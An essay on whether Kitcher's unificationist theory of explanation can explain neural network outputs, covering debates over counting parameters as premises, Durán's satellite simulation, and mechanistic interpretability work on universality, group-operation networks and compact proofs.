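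David Lewis raised the worry that the world might not be unified. Many unrelated causes might be at work, and someone obsessed with unity could still derive everything from a few patterns that have nothing to do with them. Kitcher replies that there is no causal order independent of our search for order, so there could not be a cause that never appeared in any derivation, even in the ideal long run. He does allow that the search might end with many patterns if the world turned out to be messy. Roland, in *Kitcher and the Obsessive Unifier* (2008), finds this response unsatisfactory. It has a serious drawback, because it requires us to give up the idea that causal facts hold whether or not anyone could fit them into a system. Woodward, in *Unificationism, Explanatory Internalism, and Autonomy* (2016), discusses the dispute as one between epistemic approaches, which tie explanation to our beliefs,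 and ontic approaches, which tie it to the world.

### Kitcher's remark about connectionism

Kitcher was less attached to formal derivations than his definitions suggest. In a note to the 1989 essay, he allowed that logic might prove "a ham-fisted way of developing the idea of explanatory unification". He reported that Kenneth Schaffner had suggested looking at work in artificial intelligence, and that Paul Churchland had urged him to consider the advantages of connectionism, which models thinking with networks of simple connected units.

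An argument pattern represents what different arguments have in common by listing sentences with dummy letters and the words that may replace those letters. A trained network can treat different inputs alike without such a list, because the inputs produce similar activity in its units. A physicist who sees at once that a swinging lamp and a child on a swing are the same problem may be doing something closer to this than to filling in dummy letters. Kitcher's remark is therefore about how to describe the repeated way of thinking that unifies a science. He doesn't claim that the outputs of networks have unifying explanations.

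## The dispute over unifying explanations of neural networks

Erasmus and colleagues' indefeasibility thesis holds that adding complexity to an explanation does not make the phenomenon less explainable. They tested it on four accounts of explanation, two by Hempel and two that appeal to causes or mechanisms, but not on the unificationist account. Prasetya replied that on the unificationist account the thesis is false and the breast-density classifier has no explanation. These two claims need separate treatment, because the thesis could be false even if the classifier had a good unifying explanation.

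### Prasetya's argument

Prasetya accepts the thesis for the four accounts that Erasmus and colleagues discuss, but he holds that explanation comes in degrees on the unificationist account. A set of argument patterns explains more if it yields a wider range of conclusions, needs fewer kinds of premise and is more stringent. An explanation therefore improves when its explanandum becomes more complex by covering more kinds of phenomena. Needing more kinds of premise makes the explanans more complex and the explanation worse, so complexity in the explanans can make something less explainable, which contradicts the thesis.

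Prasetya thinks that how well a theory explains depends on how efficiently it organises our beliefs, not on how easy it is to learn. The Schrödinger equation of quantum mechanics takes more mathematics to understand than Newton's law of gravitation, but he doesn't think this makes it less explanatory. He admits that any limit on the number of premises would be arbitrary, but he thinks that some cases clearly pass and others clearly fail.

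To show that the classifier fails, Prasetya treats one run of it as an argument, with the image's pixels among the premises and the grade as the conclusion. The input nodes act as dummy letters that only numbers representing the pixels may replace, so the pattern is stringent. But its range is narrow because the classifier only grades breast tissue, although Lehman's team trained and tested it on women aged 31 to 97 without excluding those with implants or earlier surgery. The pattern also has far too many premises, because he counts the weight of every node and connection as a schematic premise. Someone could join all the weights with "and" and call the result one premise, but he dismisses this as gerrymandering.

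Prasetya allows that the classifier might still have a unifying explanation if a smaller set of principles entailed all the weights. He doesn't think that AI systems in general work from small sets of principles, so he extends his conclusion to them.

Erasmus and colleagues wanted to explain the classifier's outputs, so the classifier is the thing being explained, like the solar system in Newton's theory. The point about range would apply only if the classifier were a theory of breast tissue. That the solar system covers few phenomena is no objection to Newton's theory. The relevant question is how many facts about networks we can derive with the pattern that yields the classifier's grades, and the answer depends on how we count the pattern's premises.

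### Eleven premises or one pattern

The loan network is small enough to count both ways. If each parameter is a premise, the derivation of applicant A's score begins with 11 premises, such as "The weight from income to h1 is 1" and "The weight from debt to h1 is −1". The only schematic letters left to fill stand for the applicant's income, debt and postcode digit. This pattern yields 1,210 scores, all from one bank's network.

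Alternatively, we can treat the parameters as fillings. Every node in the network fits the same short schema:

- The node receives inputs x1, …, xn and has weights w1, …, wn and bias b.
- Its sum is w1x1 + … + wnxn + b.
- Its output is g(sum).

The filling instructions say to replace each x with an applicant's details or the output of an earlier node, and each w and b with the numbers stored for that node. They also say to replace g with max(0, …) at a middle node and to leave the sum unchanged at the output. Applicant A's score then takes three rounds of the same schema:

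| Node | Inputs | Weights | Bias | Sum | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| h1 | 4, 3, 7 | 1, −1, 0 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| h2 | 4, 3, 7 | 0, 1, 0 | −2 | 1 | 1 |
| score | 1, 1 | 2, −3 | −1 | −2 | −2 |

The schema mentions no particular weights, so it would work equally well for another bank with different weights, or for a network with a hundred middle nodes. This generality distinguishes it from the gerrymandering that Prasetya rejects, such as joining 11 weights with "and" to produce a sentence that is true of one network.

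The same pattern can cover networks with different numbers of nodes, even if Kitcher requires a derivation to have as many lines as its pattern. One line can describe every node, just as one line in his pattern for Mendel's peas assigns genotypes G1, G2 "and so on" to as many relatives as the family contains.

Kitcher considers counting premises and says that something like this is correct, but he counts patterns instead. He writes that science reduces "the number of types of facts we have to accept as ultimate", and the 11 parameters are facts of one or two types.

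Prasetya quotes this sentence, and he counts types when he discusses Newton. His account of Newtonian mechanics treats the masses, positions and velocities of the planets as fillings rather than schematic premises. The sun and eight planets each have a mass, three coordinates of position and three of velocity, which makes 63 numbers that don't follow from Newton's laws. Writing those numbers into the pattern would give it at least 63 premises and limit it to our solar system. The loan network's weights should also be treated as fillings.

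### The two counts for ResNet-18

A standard ResNet-18 with four output categories has 11,178,564 parameters, so by Prasetya's count, deriving a mammogram's grade uses over 11 million schematic premises.

His count would be higher still if each connection had its own premise. The first layer has 9,408 weights, arranged in small grids that the network applies at 12,544 positions on a standard 224-by-224-pixel image. That makes about 118 million connections in this layer alone. We can reduce them to 9,408 premises because the network uses the same grids at every position, but doing so already starts to count repeated calculations as one pattern.

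If the parameters count as fillings, fewer than ten schematic sentences are enough. They cover weighted sums, a rescaling step, max(0, …), taking the largest or the average of several numbers, adding the output of an earlier layer, and choosing the category with the highest result. The version of ResNet-18 that sorts photographs into a thousand categories has about half a million more parameters, but the same sentences cover it without an additional pattern.

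*How Complexity Contributes to Learning Opacity in Machine Learning* (2026) gives another reason to think that complexity reduces unification. A phenomenon is context-sensitive if the effect of one factor depends on the others. According to the paper, such phenomena take more arguments to explain, and the more arguments there are, the more likely they are to instantiate different patterns.

The loan network is context-sensitive, and one can describe it with four separate formulas:

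- If income is above debt and debt is above 2, score = 2 × income − 5 × debt + 5.
- If income is above debt and debt is 2 or less, score = 2 × income − 2 × debt − 1.
- If income is no higher than debt and debt is above 2, score = 5 − 3 × debt.
- If income is no higher than debt and debt is 2 or less, score = −1.

A network with many more nodes can have a vast number of such formulas, but the schema with max(0, …) yields all of them because it handles the change of context within the calculation. Having more arguments makes more patterns likely only if nothing more general generates those arguments.

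### Stringency and brute facts

A defender of Prasetya could say that the schema for weighted sums is too loose to unify anything. Different weights can make the loan network do almost anything a bank might want. For example, the following setting uses the same layout and the same 11 parameters, with new values:

score = 2 × max(0, postcode − 6) − 4 × max(0, postcode − 7) − 1

The network's output is 1 when the postcode digit is 7 and negative for every other digit, so the bank would lend to everyone in area 7 and nobody else. With enough nodes, a network of this kind can approximate any continuous function over a limited range of inputs. Newton's laws are much more restrictive, since no choice of masses and velocities will make a lone planet travel round its star in a square.

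The two theories do differ in this way, but Kitcher means something slightly different by stringency. For him, it depends on how tightly the instructions restrict what may replace each letter. He also requires every premise to belong to our accepted beliefs. The bank's file fixes the weights, just as astronomical measurements fix the mass of Mars, so nobody explaining A's refusal may choose different weights.

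Kitcher's rule for comparing stringency applies to our two patterns because we can write them with matching sentences and the same classification. The pattern with the weights written in is more stringent because it permits fewer substitutions, but it covers only one network, so a thousand networks would need a thousand such patterns. Kitcher doesn't say how to weigh stringency against the number of patterns. However, writing the mass of Mars into Newton's pattern would also make that pattern more stringent, and no unificationist wants a separate pattern for each planet. Using stringency to support Prasetya's count would therefore imply that Newtonian mechanics is less unifying too.

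His position is stronger if we count individual brute facts instead of types. An astronomer can derive the planets' positions on any number of dates from 63 numbers, and the loan network's 11 parameters yield 1,210 scores. The classifier, by contrast, has 11.2 million parameters, and Lehman's team had only 58,894 mammograms, or one for every 190 parameters. Accepting each grade without explanation would leave a hospital with fewer brute facts until it had graded more than 11 million mammograms.

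This comparison captures what seems wrong with a printout of the weights as an explanation. But it doesn't establish that complexity as such is the problem, because the result depends on how much people use the network. A chatbot with a trillion parameters may produce far more than a trillion tokens, and would then do better by this measure than the classifier.

The parameters don't have to be brute facts either, which makes Prasetya's exception important. The weights of a trained network follow from the layout, the starting values, the training examples and their order, and gradient descent's rule for changing each weight, which is the same for all 11 million. The training examples are numerous, but the hospital already accepts them as records of its patients. This adds only a few brute facts: the layout, the step size, the seed that generated the starting values, and some details of the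 procedure. The derivation would be far too long for anyone to follow, but Prasetya can't object to that, since he doesn't count difficulty against the Schrödinger equation.

So the exception seems to apply to any network whose makers kept complete records. It doesn't help outsiders who lack the full data recipe. Outsiders lack it for all the open releases that Mozilla compared, so they still have to accept those models' parameters as brute facts.

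A derivation of every weight might also be the wrong explanation, even for someone who could complete it. Kitcher describes a city where, over a century, about 1.04 boys are born for every girl. One could in principle derive this ratio from the details of every conception and pregnancy. He thinks we should instead explain it by noting that natural selection favours roughly equal numbers of the sexes at reproductive age, and that more boys than girls die before reaching it. This also explains similar ratios in other cities. Replaying the classifier's training is like tracing all the pregnancies. It lets us derive the weights, and with them the grades, but it gives us no reason to expect similar results from a network trained with a different seed.

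### Do less unifying derivations explain?

Erasmus and Brunet (2022), in *Interpretability and Unification*, accept that a description of all the weights may add many premises and yield few conclusions. They deny that this prevents it from being an explanation. Their argument has four steps:

- Every derivation in Kitcher's explanatory store is a deduction, and so a DN explanation.
- Prasetya grants that a DN explanation remains one when someone makes it more complex.
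- The more complex derivation may instantiate a new pattern, with more schematic sentences. It may then belong to a less unifying set of derivations instead of the explanatory store.
- The less unifying set still unifies our beliefs to some degree, so its members are still explanations, though they may add less to our understanding.

Kitcher's text contradicts the last step. He writes that a derivation "must belong to the explanatory store" to count as an acceptable ideal explanation, and he defines the store as the set that best unifies our beliefs. Valentino and Freitas also read him as accepting only the best explanation available at the time. Erasmus and Brunet's paraphrase omits "best", so it requires only that a derivation belong to a set that unifies our beliefs.

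The word "acceptable" may have contributed to the misreading, because Kitcher uses it in two senses. In the weaker sense, a set of derivations is acceptable if every step is valid and we believe every premise. These sets are only candidates, and Kitcher then selects the one that unifies best.

The opening step also has a problem, because Kitcher's view that all explanations are deductions doesn't imply that all deductions explain. He gives the example of the formulas for solving equations of the first four degrees. By the end of the eighteenth century, mathematicians had derived each formula by its own method, but Joseph-Louis Lagrange thought that these derivations didn't show why such formulas exist. Évariste Galois later found a general test for whether an equation can be solved by such a formula, which explains all four cases. Kitcher calls the earlier derivations nonexplanatory, although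 they were valid and had true premises.

The example also shows that derivations in his sense need not be DN explanations, since proofs in pure mathematics contain no laws of nature. This helps anyone who wants to explain a network. A DN explanation needs a law, and it was unclear whether the formula for the network's output is a law or just mathematics. A unificationist can use the formula in either case.

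Páez calls Erasmus and Brunet's argument parasitic on their defence of DN explanations. That is fair to this part of their reply, which works only if a deduction counts as an explanation regardless of how well it unifies. This assumption is a serious weakness because it implies that a flagpole's shadow explains the flagpole's height, though less well than the usual explanation does.

Prasetya can't press this objection very hard, because he also makes explanation a matter of degree. If a set that unifies less explains less, a derivation from the classifier's weights should explain a little. He avoids this result by treating "explanation" as a vague word, like "tall", that clearly doesn't apply to some cases. Kitcher's own view doesn't allow degrees here.

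On that view, the indefeasibility thesis is false, as Prasetya claims. If A's postcode digit is added to the premise about income and debt, it still follows from the more complex premise that A is refused. But the pattern with the postcode covers fewer applicants, so it doesn't belong in the explanatory store, just as the magician's pattern for hexed salt doesn't. The derivation therefore no longer explains why A is refused.

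Other additions do no harm. Kitcher notes that chemists can extend their explanation of why neon forms no compounds by using quantum mechanics to derive how its electron shells fill. The longer explanation is more complex, but many other explanations in the store already use quantum mechanics. Whether an addition does harm depends on whether its premises fit patterns that we use to explain other things. A network's weights fit such a pattern if we count them as fillings, so the thesis can be false while the classifier's grades remain explainable.

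### Shared methods and shared explanations

Erasmus and Brunet also argue that unification is a property of theories, and that Prasetya was wrong to look for it in the explanation of a single system. They concede that there may be no Newton or Darwin of AI, but argue that AI research already has some unity. Researchers use gradient descent to train many different systems. The ResNet-18 architecture can both grade breast density and sort photographs into a thousand categories. Methods of interpreting networks, such as approximating them with decision trees, also apply to many networks.

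This reply is better than the other because it compares theories with theories. But using the same method to study many things is different from explaining them in the same way. Biologists and metallurgists both use microscopes, but this doesn't make cells and steel instances of one pattern.

In *Should attention be all we need?*, Fishman and Hancox-Li (2022) examine this difference for transformers, the type of network behind today's language models. Engineers designed transformers for translation, then found that they worked well on images, speech and protein structures. Many researchers welcomed this as a unification of their field. Fishman and Hancox-Li compare it with the unification that Friedman saw in the kinetic theory of gases. They then consider three facts that a common architecture might explain.

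A shared architecture could explain any similarity between AI and human intelligence only if the networks resembled brains. Fishman and Hancox-Li cite six minimum conditions that O'Reilly set out in 1998 for a biologically inspired network. The networks of that time met two of them, and those of 2022 hardly did better. Transformers weren't derived from biology at all.

Neural networks can generalise because of their inductive biases, meaning the kinds of function they tend to learn when several fit the training data. An account of these biases would explain a good deal about why networks work, but in 2022 researchers couldn't specify them even for simple networks trained by gradient descent.

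The last is the success of one model at many tasks. This would have a unified explanation if the model used a few mechanisms for all of them, such as one for comparing quantities and another for assigning meanings to words, but not if it were in effect many separate models. Fishman and Hancox-Li thought it unclear which description was more accurate, and called the prospects for explanatory unification "mixed". *A Model of Understanding in Deep Learning Systems* (2026) treats fragmentation as common in trained networks, and cites Beckmann and Queloz's observation that language models handle different tasks by "parallel, heterogeneous mechanisms".

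We can divide the ResNet example in Erasmus and Brunet's reply in the same way. The layout helps to unify the outputs, because we derive a grade of "dense" and a label of "horse" by the same steps, with different weights and pixels. But the layout doesn't explain why the network succeeds at both tasks, since with random weights it would succeed at neither. Fishman and Hancox-Li also report that older convolutional ResNets became competitive with transformers on large image collections once engineers added some of the transformers' design improvements. If two architectures do equally well, the distinctive features of either are unlikely to be the whole reason for its success.

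Gradient descent has a better claim to be an argument pattern. Engineers use it only as a tool for deciding what to do next, but its rule for changing weights can also serve as a premise from which we can derive the final weights of any network trained with it. That rule would then provide the smaller set of principles that Prasetya asked for. Erasmus and Brunet don't make this argument, but it would strengthen their reply.

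Decision trees fitted to networks have a weaker claim to be unifying explanations. The procedure for fitting them is general, but each tree consists of rules about one network. These rules are usually false in some cases, and Kitcher allows only premises that we accept. The tree that refuses everyone with a debt of 3 or more therefore can't contribute a derivation to Kitcher's explanatory store unless someone restricts its rules to the applicants for whom they hold.

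Fishman and Hancox-Li do see a benefit in shared tools, since someone who works on images can now borrow techniques from papers about language. They are less sure that one architecture makes the field simpler, because it replaces many small models with fewer but more complex ones. The usual examples of unification in science don't involve this trade-off. Whether a single model with a trillion parameters is simpler than a thousand small ones depends again on whether we count patterns or parameters.

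### Durán's satellite

Before this dispute, the philosopher Juan Durán had applied Kitcher's account to computer programs. His *Varying the explanatory span* (2017) discusses a simulation of a satellite about as heavy as Neptune's moon Triton, on an elongated orbit around a planet about as heavy as Jupiter. The planet's gravity stretches the satellite most when the two are closest. The program represents the satellite as three masses joined by springs, which lose energy as they stretch and shrink. It calculates the orbit's eccentricity, which is 0 for a circle and increases as the orbit becomes more elongated. In the resulting graph, the eccentricity spikes each time the satellite passes closest to the planet and also drifts slowly downwards.

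Earlier philosophers had taken the underlying mathematical model as the explanans and the real phenomenon as the explanandum, with the computer only doing the calculations. Durán instead derives the simulation's results from the simulation model, which is the model as programmers have coded it. The code contains things that the original equations don't, such as the springs and the rounding errors, and these can affect the results. He asks only afterwards whether the results are also true of a real satellite.

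He sets out the derivation in Kitcher's form. The program's variables and subroutines supply the schematic sentences, including one that calculates the forces between every pair of bodies, however many there are. The filling instructions supply values such as the masses, the starting distance of 100,000 km and the starting eccentricity of 0.6. The same code would describe other satellites if given other values, and it could describe electric charges if given another force law. When he can't state an error as a schematic sentence, he puts it in a comments section, which Kitcher also used for additional information.

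The reconstruction has two weaknesses that also matter for networks. One is that the code does not entail the conclusion that the spikes are "due to an exchange between spin and orbital angular momentum". The code entails the eccentricity at each moment, and therefore that there are spikes, but a person who knows mechanics has to add what they are due to. Similarly, a network's code entails a grade of "dense" without describing what in the image was responsible.

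Durán also attributes the downward drift to rounding errors and says that the mathematical model can't account for it. But the model's physics predicts a drift in that direction. As the springs lose energy, the orbit's average size, a, must shrink. The orbital angular momentum, which depends on a × (1 − e²), where e is the eccentricity, stays roughly constant. With e at 0.6, 1 − e² is 0.64. If a shrinks by 10%, 1 − e² must rise to about 0.71, so e falls to about 0.54. Rounding may contribute to the drift, but Durán reports no test that separates the two causes, such as running the program with springs that lose no energy to see whether the drift disappears. Without such a test, we can't tell which parts of the code explain the result, even if we have all of it.

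### From simulations to trained networks

Much of Durán's account applies to a trained network. The output follows from the code and the numbers supplied to it, the layers can take the place of the subroutines, and the weights can fill in the schema as the masses do. The explanation can also include rounding errors, which helps with language models whose answers depend on the order in which numbers are added.

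His reason for choosing Kitcher's account is harder to apply to the classifier. He argues that the account suits simulations because people design and code them using accepted scientific knowledge. On his account, we understand the spikes by first fitting them into the simulation model and then, because that model relies on Newtonian mechanics, into our wider knowledge of orbits. We can complete the first stage for the classifier by deriving a grade from the network's calculation. But people designed only the network's layout and training procedure, and no part of radiology entails the weights or explains what most of them represent.

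This contrast between simulations and networks is one of degree. No theory implies that a satellite consists of three masses on springs; the modellers chose that device because it was convenient and behaved roughly as they wanted. Durán (2023), in *The Non-theory-driven Character of Computer Simulations and Their Role as Exploratory Strategies*, goes further and argues that simulations can characterise phenomena without a conceptual framework that a mathematical model supplies in advance. If that is right, the results of some simulations are also hard to connect with accepted theory. But a modeller can usually say what each variable was meant to represent, whereas nobody assigned a meaning to the classifier's weights.

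Durán's *Dissecting scientific explanation in AI (sXAI)* (2021), which concerns medical AI, remains neutral about which theory of explanation is correct rather than simply extending his unificationist account. It examines what the explanans, the explanandum and the relation between them should be, as well as who receives the explanation and in what context. One of its main objections to existing work is that people have long treated classifications as explanations. If a network grades a mammogram as "dense", the grade does not explain to a doctor why the network chose it.

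## Whether different networks share internal patterns

Prasetya asked for a small set of principles behind a network's weights. Replaying the training explains only one network's weights, so a few mechanisms that recur across trained networks would be more useful. Researchers in mechanistic interpretability, which explains a network's behaviour by the computations inside it, use the term "universality hypothesis" for the claim that such mechanisms exist. According to this hypothesis, networks trained on similar tasks learn similar features (the properties that their activity represents) and similar circuits (linked features that carry out a task together).

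Researchers disagree about how much depends on the hypothesis that different networks share internal patterns. *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) calls it a fundamental premise of the field. The paper argues that if the hypothesis were false, each network could have its own procedure for every task, and attempts to understand language models would be practically doomed. Chughtai, Chan and Nanda (2023) drew a milder conclusion in *A Toy Model of Universality*, arguing that if the hypothesis is false, researchers should spend less time on small networks and build automated tools that interpret each large model directly. They tested the hypothesis on networks small enough to analyze completely.

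### Addition on a clock

On a 12-hour clock, 9 + 5 is 2. Mathematicians call this addition modulo 12. Nanda and others had trained a network to add modulo 113 and then worked out from its weights how it did so. The network treats numbers as rotations, as Chughtai and colleagues describe. Here is the same algorithm on a 12-hour clock:

1. Look up each input as an angle. At 30° per hour, 9 becomes 270° and 5 becomes 150°. The network stores the sine and cosine of each angle.
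2. Add the angles. The sum is 420°, which is the same direction as 60°. The network has only sines and cosines to work with, so it relies on identities such as cos(α + β) = cos α cos β − sin α sin β.
3. Score each possible answer by the cosine of the difference between its angle and 60°. The cosine is highest, at 1, when the difference is zero, which happens for the answer 2.

The answers 1 and 3 score 0.87, close to the score of 1 for the answer 2. The network therefore runs the same steps at several frequencies, each a different number of degrees per hour. At 150° per hour, the answer 2 still scores 1, but 1 and 3 score −0.87. When we add the two sets of scores, 2 gets a total of 2 and no other answer gets more than 1.

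Kitcher would call this an argument pattern with the frequency as one of its dummy letters. Two networks that use different frequencies have different weights, but the derivations of their answers have the same steps.

### From clocks to shuffles

Chughtai and colleagues extended the algorithm to other groups. A group is a set of operations that can be combined and undone, such as the turns of a clock hand or the shuffles of a pack of cards. Five cards can be shuffled in 120 ways. The network receives two of these shuffles and must output the single shuffle that has the same effect as doing one and then the other.

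Mathematicians can represent each shuffle by a matrix, a square grid of numbers, in such a way that multiplying two matrices gives the matrix of the combined shuffle. The rotations of a clock hand are a simple case. On the team's account, the network looks up the matrices for a and b, multiplies them, and scores each possible answer c by

score(c) = tr(ρ(a) ρ(b) ρ(c)⁻¹)

Here ρ(a) is the matrix for a, ρ(c)⁻¹ is the matrix that undoes ρ(c), and tr is the trace, the sum of the numbers on the diagonal. If c is the right answer, ρ(c)⁻¹ undoes the other two matrices and leaves the identity matrix. No matrix in the representation has a larger trace than the identity.

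A group has several basic representations, and a network may use any of them. For five cards, the simplest records only whether a shuffle amounts to an even or odd number of swaps. The main network in the study used this representation and one made of 4-by-4 matrices. The two accounted for 85% of the variation in its scores, and removing the other 15% did not worsen its performance.

The team then examined 56 networks, covering seven groups and two network designs, with four random seeds for each combination. All of them fitted the account, but they used different representations, even when only the seed differed. Another 50 networks, trained on five-card shuffles, also varied in how many representations they learned. The most common number was two, and no network learned the representation with 6-by-6 matrices. Chughtai and colleagues concluded that the evidence supports weak universality,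 the view that networks follow common principles but carry them out in somewhat arbitrary ways. It counts against strong universality, the view that the same features and circuits appear in every network trained in a similar way.

Weak universality is enough for a unificationist, because the representations can count as fillings in a shared argument pattern. But someone who explains a network's answers this way still has to accept as a brute fact which representations it uses.

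### Two accounts of the same network

In *Grokking Group Multiplication with Cosets*, Stander, Yu and colleagues (2023) recreated the experiment for five and six cards and concluded instead that the neurons track where cards go.

When two shuffles are applied in turn, the first moves card 5 to some position i, and the second moves whatever card is in position j to position 1. Card 5 therefore ends up in position 1 only if i equals j. A single neuron can test for this by adding one value for each shuffle. The second shuffle's value is 4, 2, 0, −2 or −4 when j is 1, 2, 3, 4 or 5, respectively. The first shuffle's value is set by i in the same way but with the opposite sign, so the sum is 0 exactly when i equals j.

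If i is 2 and j is 4, the sum is −2 − 2 = −4. The function max(0, …) turns this into 0, so the neuron gives the same output as for a match. A partner neuron with all its signs reversed outputs 4, which distinguishes the two cases. Both neurons output 0 only when card 5 ends up in position 1. Otherwise, the output layer favours answers that put the card elsewhere. The 25 combinations of card and position are enough to identify every shuffle. Mathematicians call the set of shuffles that move a given card to a given position a coset, hence the paper's title.

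One team thought the neurons multiply matrices, and the other thought they test for cosets. Ayonrinde and Jaburi call the two mechanisms inconsistent. The networks' answers can't show which account is right, since both accounts yield the correct answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish behavioural faithfulness, which requires an explanation to give the same outputs as the model, from explanatory faithfulness, which requires its intermediate steps to match the model's own. Hempel's truth condition also requires explanatory faithfulness if the premises describe those steps.

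Both teams tested their accounts by altering a network's activity. When Chughtai and colleagues removed the parts that were essential according to their account, the network's performance collapsed. Stander and colleagues also got results that fitted their own account, which was based on cosets. But when other researchers later made the same alterations to a network for which the coset account could not be right, the results went in the same direction. Such experiments can refute an account, but passing them is weak evidence that it is true.

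### Proofs as a test of an account

*Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability* (Gross, Agrawal and colleagues, 2024) introduced the Compact Proofs method, which guaranteed an accuracy of at least 55% for the loan network. The method is a stricter test of an account, because a mistaken account lowers the proved accuracy but can never raise it above the true accuracy.

Researchers trained 151 small transformers, identical except for the random seed, to read four whole numbers from 0 to 63 and output the largest. On average, the networks were right on 99.92% of the roughly 16.8 million possible inputs. All 151 used the same method. A network's attention step sets how much weight each number gets, and in these networks raising a number by 1 multiplied its weight by about 3.4. Given 17, 60, 3 and 59, a typical network would put about 77% of its attention on 60 and nearly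 all the rest on 59. The network then copies what it attends to, so 60 gets the highest score.

The team wrote 102 proof strategies that used this account to different degrees. Four of them show the trade-off:

| How the proof proceeds | Proved accuracy | Arithmetic operations | Numbers left unexplained |
|---|---|---|---|
| Runs the network on every input | 99.92% | 141 trillion | 1.1 billion |
| Checks only inputs with at most three different numbers | 95.3% | 34 million | 16,000 |
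| Also treats all sufficiently small numbers alike | 70.2% | 2 million | 8,000 |
| Also simplifies the attention rule | 67.5% | 4 million | 4,000 |

(The proved accuracies are averages over the 151 networks, and the team rounded the last two columns to powers of 2.)

The length of a proof measures how far an account compresses the network's behaviour. A proof that runs the network on every input treats each answer as a separate fact. A shorter proof has to cover many inputs at once, which it can do only by using a regularity in the weights. In the loan network, for example, one inequality proved the answer for all 660 applicants with a debt of 5 or more. If the regularity holds only approximately, the proof must allow for the error, which lowers the accuracy it can guarantee. A short proof that guarantees high accuracy therefore needs an account that is both simple and nearly true. Gross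 and colleagues found that proofs of the same length guaranteed higher accuracy for the networks that fitted the simplified attention rule more closely.

The main obstacle is that small errors combine. If an account describes five parts of a network, each with a slight error, the errors may largely cancel out in practice. But unless the researchers know why they cancel, they have to assume in the proof that the errors all push in the worst direction. When the team simplified several parts of the attention step separately, the worst-case error was orders of magnitude larger than the real one, and the proof guaranteed almost nothing. They suspect that there is often no short explanation people could follow for why such errors stay small. These transformers had only one layer, and the problem would be worse in larger networks, where errors can build up from layer to layer.

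### Corners of a tetrahedron

*Towards a unified and verified understanding of group-operation networks* (Wu, Jaburi and colleagues, 2024) uses such proofs to test the two accounts of the card-shuffling networks. It also proposes a third account that combines them.

Every shuffle of four cards corresponds to a rotation or reflection of a tetrahedron that moves its four corners in the same way. The matrices in the first account are these rotations and reflections, and the card positions in the second are the corners. For five cards, the corresponding shape is four-dimensional and has five corners. According to Wu and colleagues, the network's neurons form circuits that each use one such shape, with a neuron for every pair of corners. Each earlier team noticed a real property of single neurons but missed how the neurons work together.

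The team trained 100 networks on five-card shuffles and used each account to try to prove how accurate they were. Proofs based on the coset account guaranteed nothing for any network. Proofs based on the new account guaranteed at least 95% accuracy for 45 networks, in about a third of the time needed to run every input. They guaranteed nothing for roughly half the networks, many of which depart from the account, for example by lacking neurons for some pairs of corners. The team claims to understand only about half of the networks, although all 100 have both of the properties that the earlier teams noticed.

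Wu and colleagues acknowledge that a failed proof doesn't refute an account, because the researchers may have translated the account into a proof poorly. The coset account's result of zero is therefore weaker evidence than the new account's successes. Even so, on a task that mathematicians understand completely, networks that differed only in their random seed did not all fit a single detailed description.

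The new account does explain one fact that had been left unexplained. Chughtai and colleagues had been puzzled that networks learned one representation with 4-by-4 matrices much more often than another of the same size. The smallest shape for the common one has 5 corners, so its circuit needs 25 neurons, while the rarer one needs 10 corners and 100 neurons. Ranking all the representations by number of corners matches the order of how often networks learn them, but ranking them by matrix size does not.

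Researchers have tried a similar reconciliation for two algorithms that networks use for clock arithmetic, nicknamed "clock" and "pizza". *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (2025) argues that both are approximate versions of the Chinese remainder theorem. By that theorem, for example, the remainders after dividing by 3 and by 4 identify any number from 0 to 11, so remainders of 2 and 1 identify 5. In a pizza network that added modulo 59, a neuron that responded strongly to one number also responded strongly to the numbers 4 above and 4 below it. Other groups of neurons have other spacings, and together the groups identify the answer. An appendix reports the same structure in a clock network.

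The more abstract the description, the easier it is to find agreement between networks. All networks that add correctly fit the description "takes a and b, and outputs a + b", but using it to explain their correct answers would be circular. A description of a shared algorithm must include information about the weights to explain the outputs, and compact proofs are one way to check that it does.

### Evidence from larger models

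The evidence is much less complete for large models, though some features seem to recur. Chughtai and colleagues cite work from 2020 that found curve detectors, neurons that respond to curved edges, in the early layers of many image networks, with similar circuits behind them. In language models, the best-known example is the induction head, a component that continues repeated sequences. If "Mrs Dalloway" appears early in a text, an induction head makes "Dalloway" more likely after the next "Mrs". Ayonrinde and Jaburi cite evidence that language models use induction heads in many tasks. They say the search for features and algorithms common to many models has had mixed results, and *Unboxing the Black Box* (2025) treats universality as something that researchers studying circuits might one day prove.

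Researchers need to know that circuits are stable within one model before comparing them between models. *How Much Do Circuits Tell Us?* (2026) tests this in language models by checking whether circuits are consistent, meaning that mostly the same units recur in different examples of a task, and specific, meaning that unrelated tasks have different circuits. The paper finds that circuits made of large components are consistent but not specific, while circuits made of single neurons are specific but not consistent.

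Both results make universality harder to test. If the same large components appear for almost any task, finding them in two models is weak evidence that the models do a particular task in the same way. Single neurons don't provide a better test, because their circuits change from one example to the next within a model, so there is no fixed circuit to look for in another.

Single neurons in large models often respond to several unrelated things, so researchers train a second network, called a sparse autoencoder, to rewrite the model's activity as a combination of a few features from a long list. *Mechanistic Interpretability Needs a Logic of Inference* (2026) cites 2025 work by Leask and others to point out that this list is not unique. The same activity can be divided up in more than one way, so a mismatch between two models' features may come from the autoencoders. Ayonrinde and Jaburi report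 that one variant restores uniqueness by selecting the features that give the shortest description of the activity, instead of those that keep the number of active features low. They still consider it an open question how to ensure that the features affect what the model does.

Other researchers directly compare patterns of activity instead of features, using statistical measures such as canonical correlation analysis and centred kernel alignment. Roughly, centred kernel alignment gives a high score if inputs that produce similar activity in one network also do so in the other. Chughtai and colleagues doubt that such measures capture what matters, since networks may learn similar features in different ways.

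Two networks can use the same algorithm for clock arithmetic and still score low on a similarity measure based on their activity. In a network that uses only a 30° rotation per hour, 9 and 10 are 30° apart and produce similar activity. In a network that uses only 150° per hour, they are 150° apart and produce very different activity. A low score is therefore compatible with the weak universality that a unificationist needs.

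### Unification in bits

Ayonrinde and Jaburi wanted a general way to choose between explanations like those of the shuffling networks. They list properties of explanations that they consider signs of truth, and define most of them mathematically. The properties come from several schools in the philosophy of science.

Ayonrinde and Jaburi start from the idea that explaining is closely related to compressing. A pendulum's equation and starting position can replace a long table of its positions, but only because its motion is regular. They count a compression as an explanation only if it aids understanding, which a zip file needn't do even though it is shorter than the original.

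What they call co-explanation measures how much better an account E predicts several observations together than it predicts them separately:

co-explanation = log [P(x₁, …, xₙ | E) / (P(x₁ | E) × … × P(xₙ | E))]

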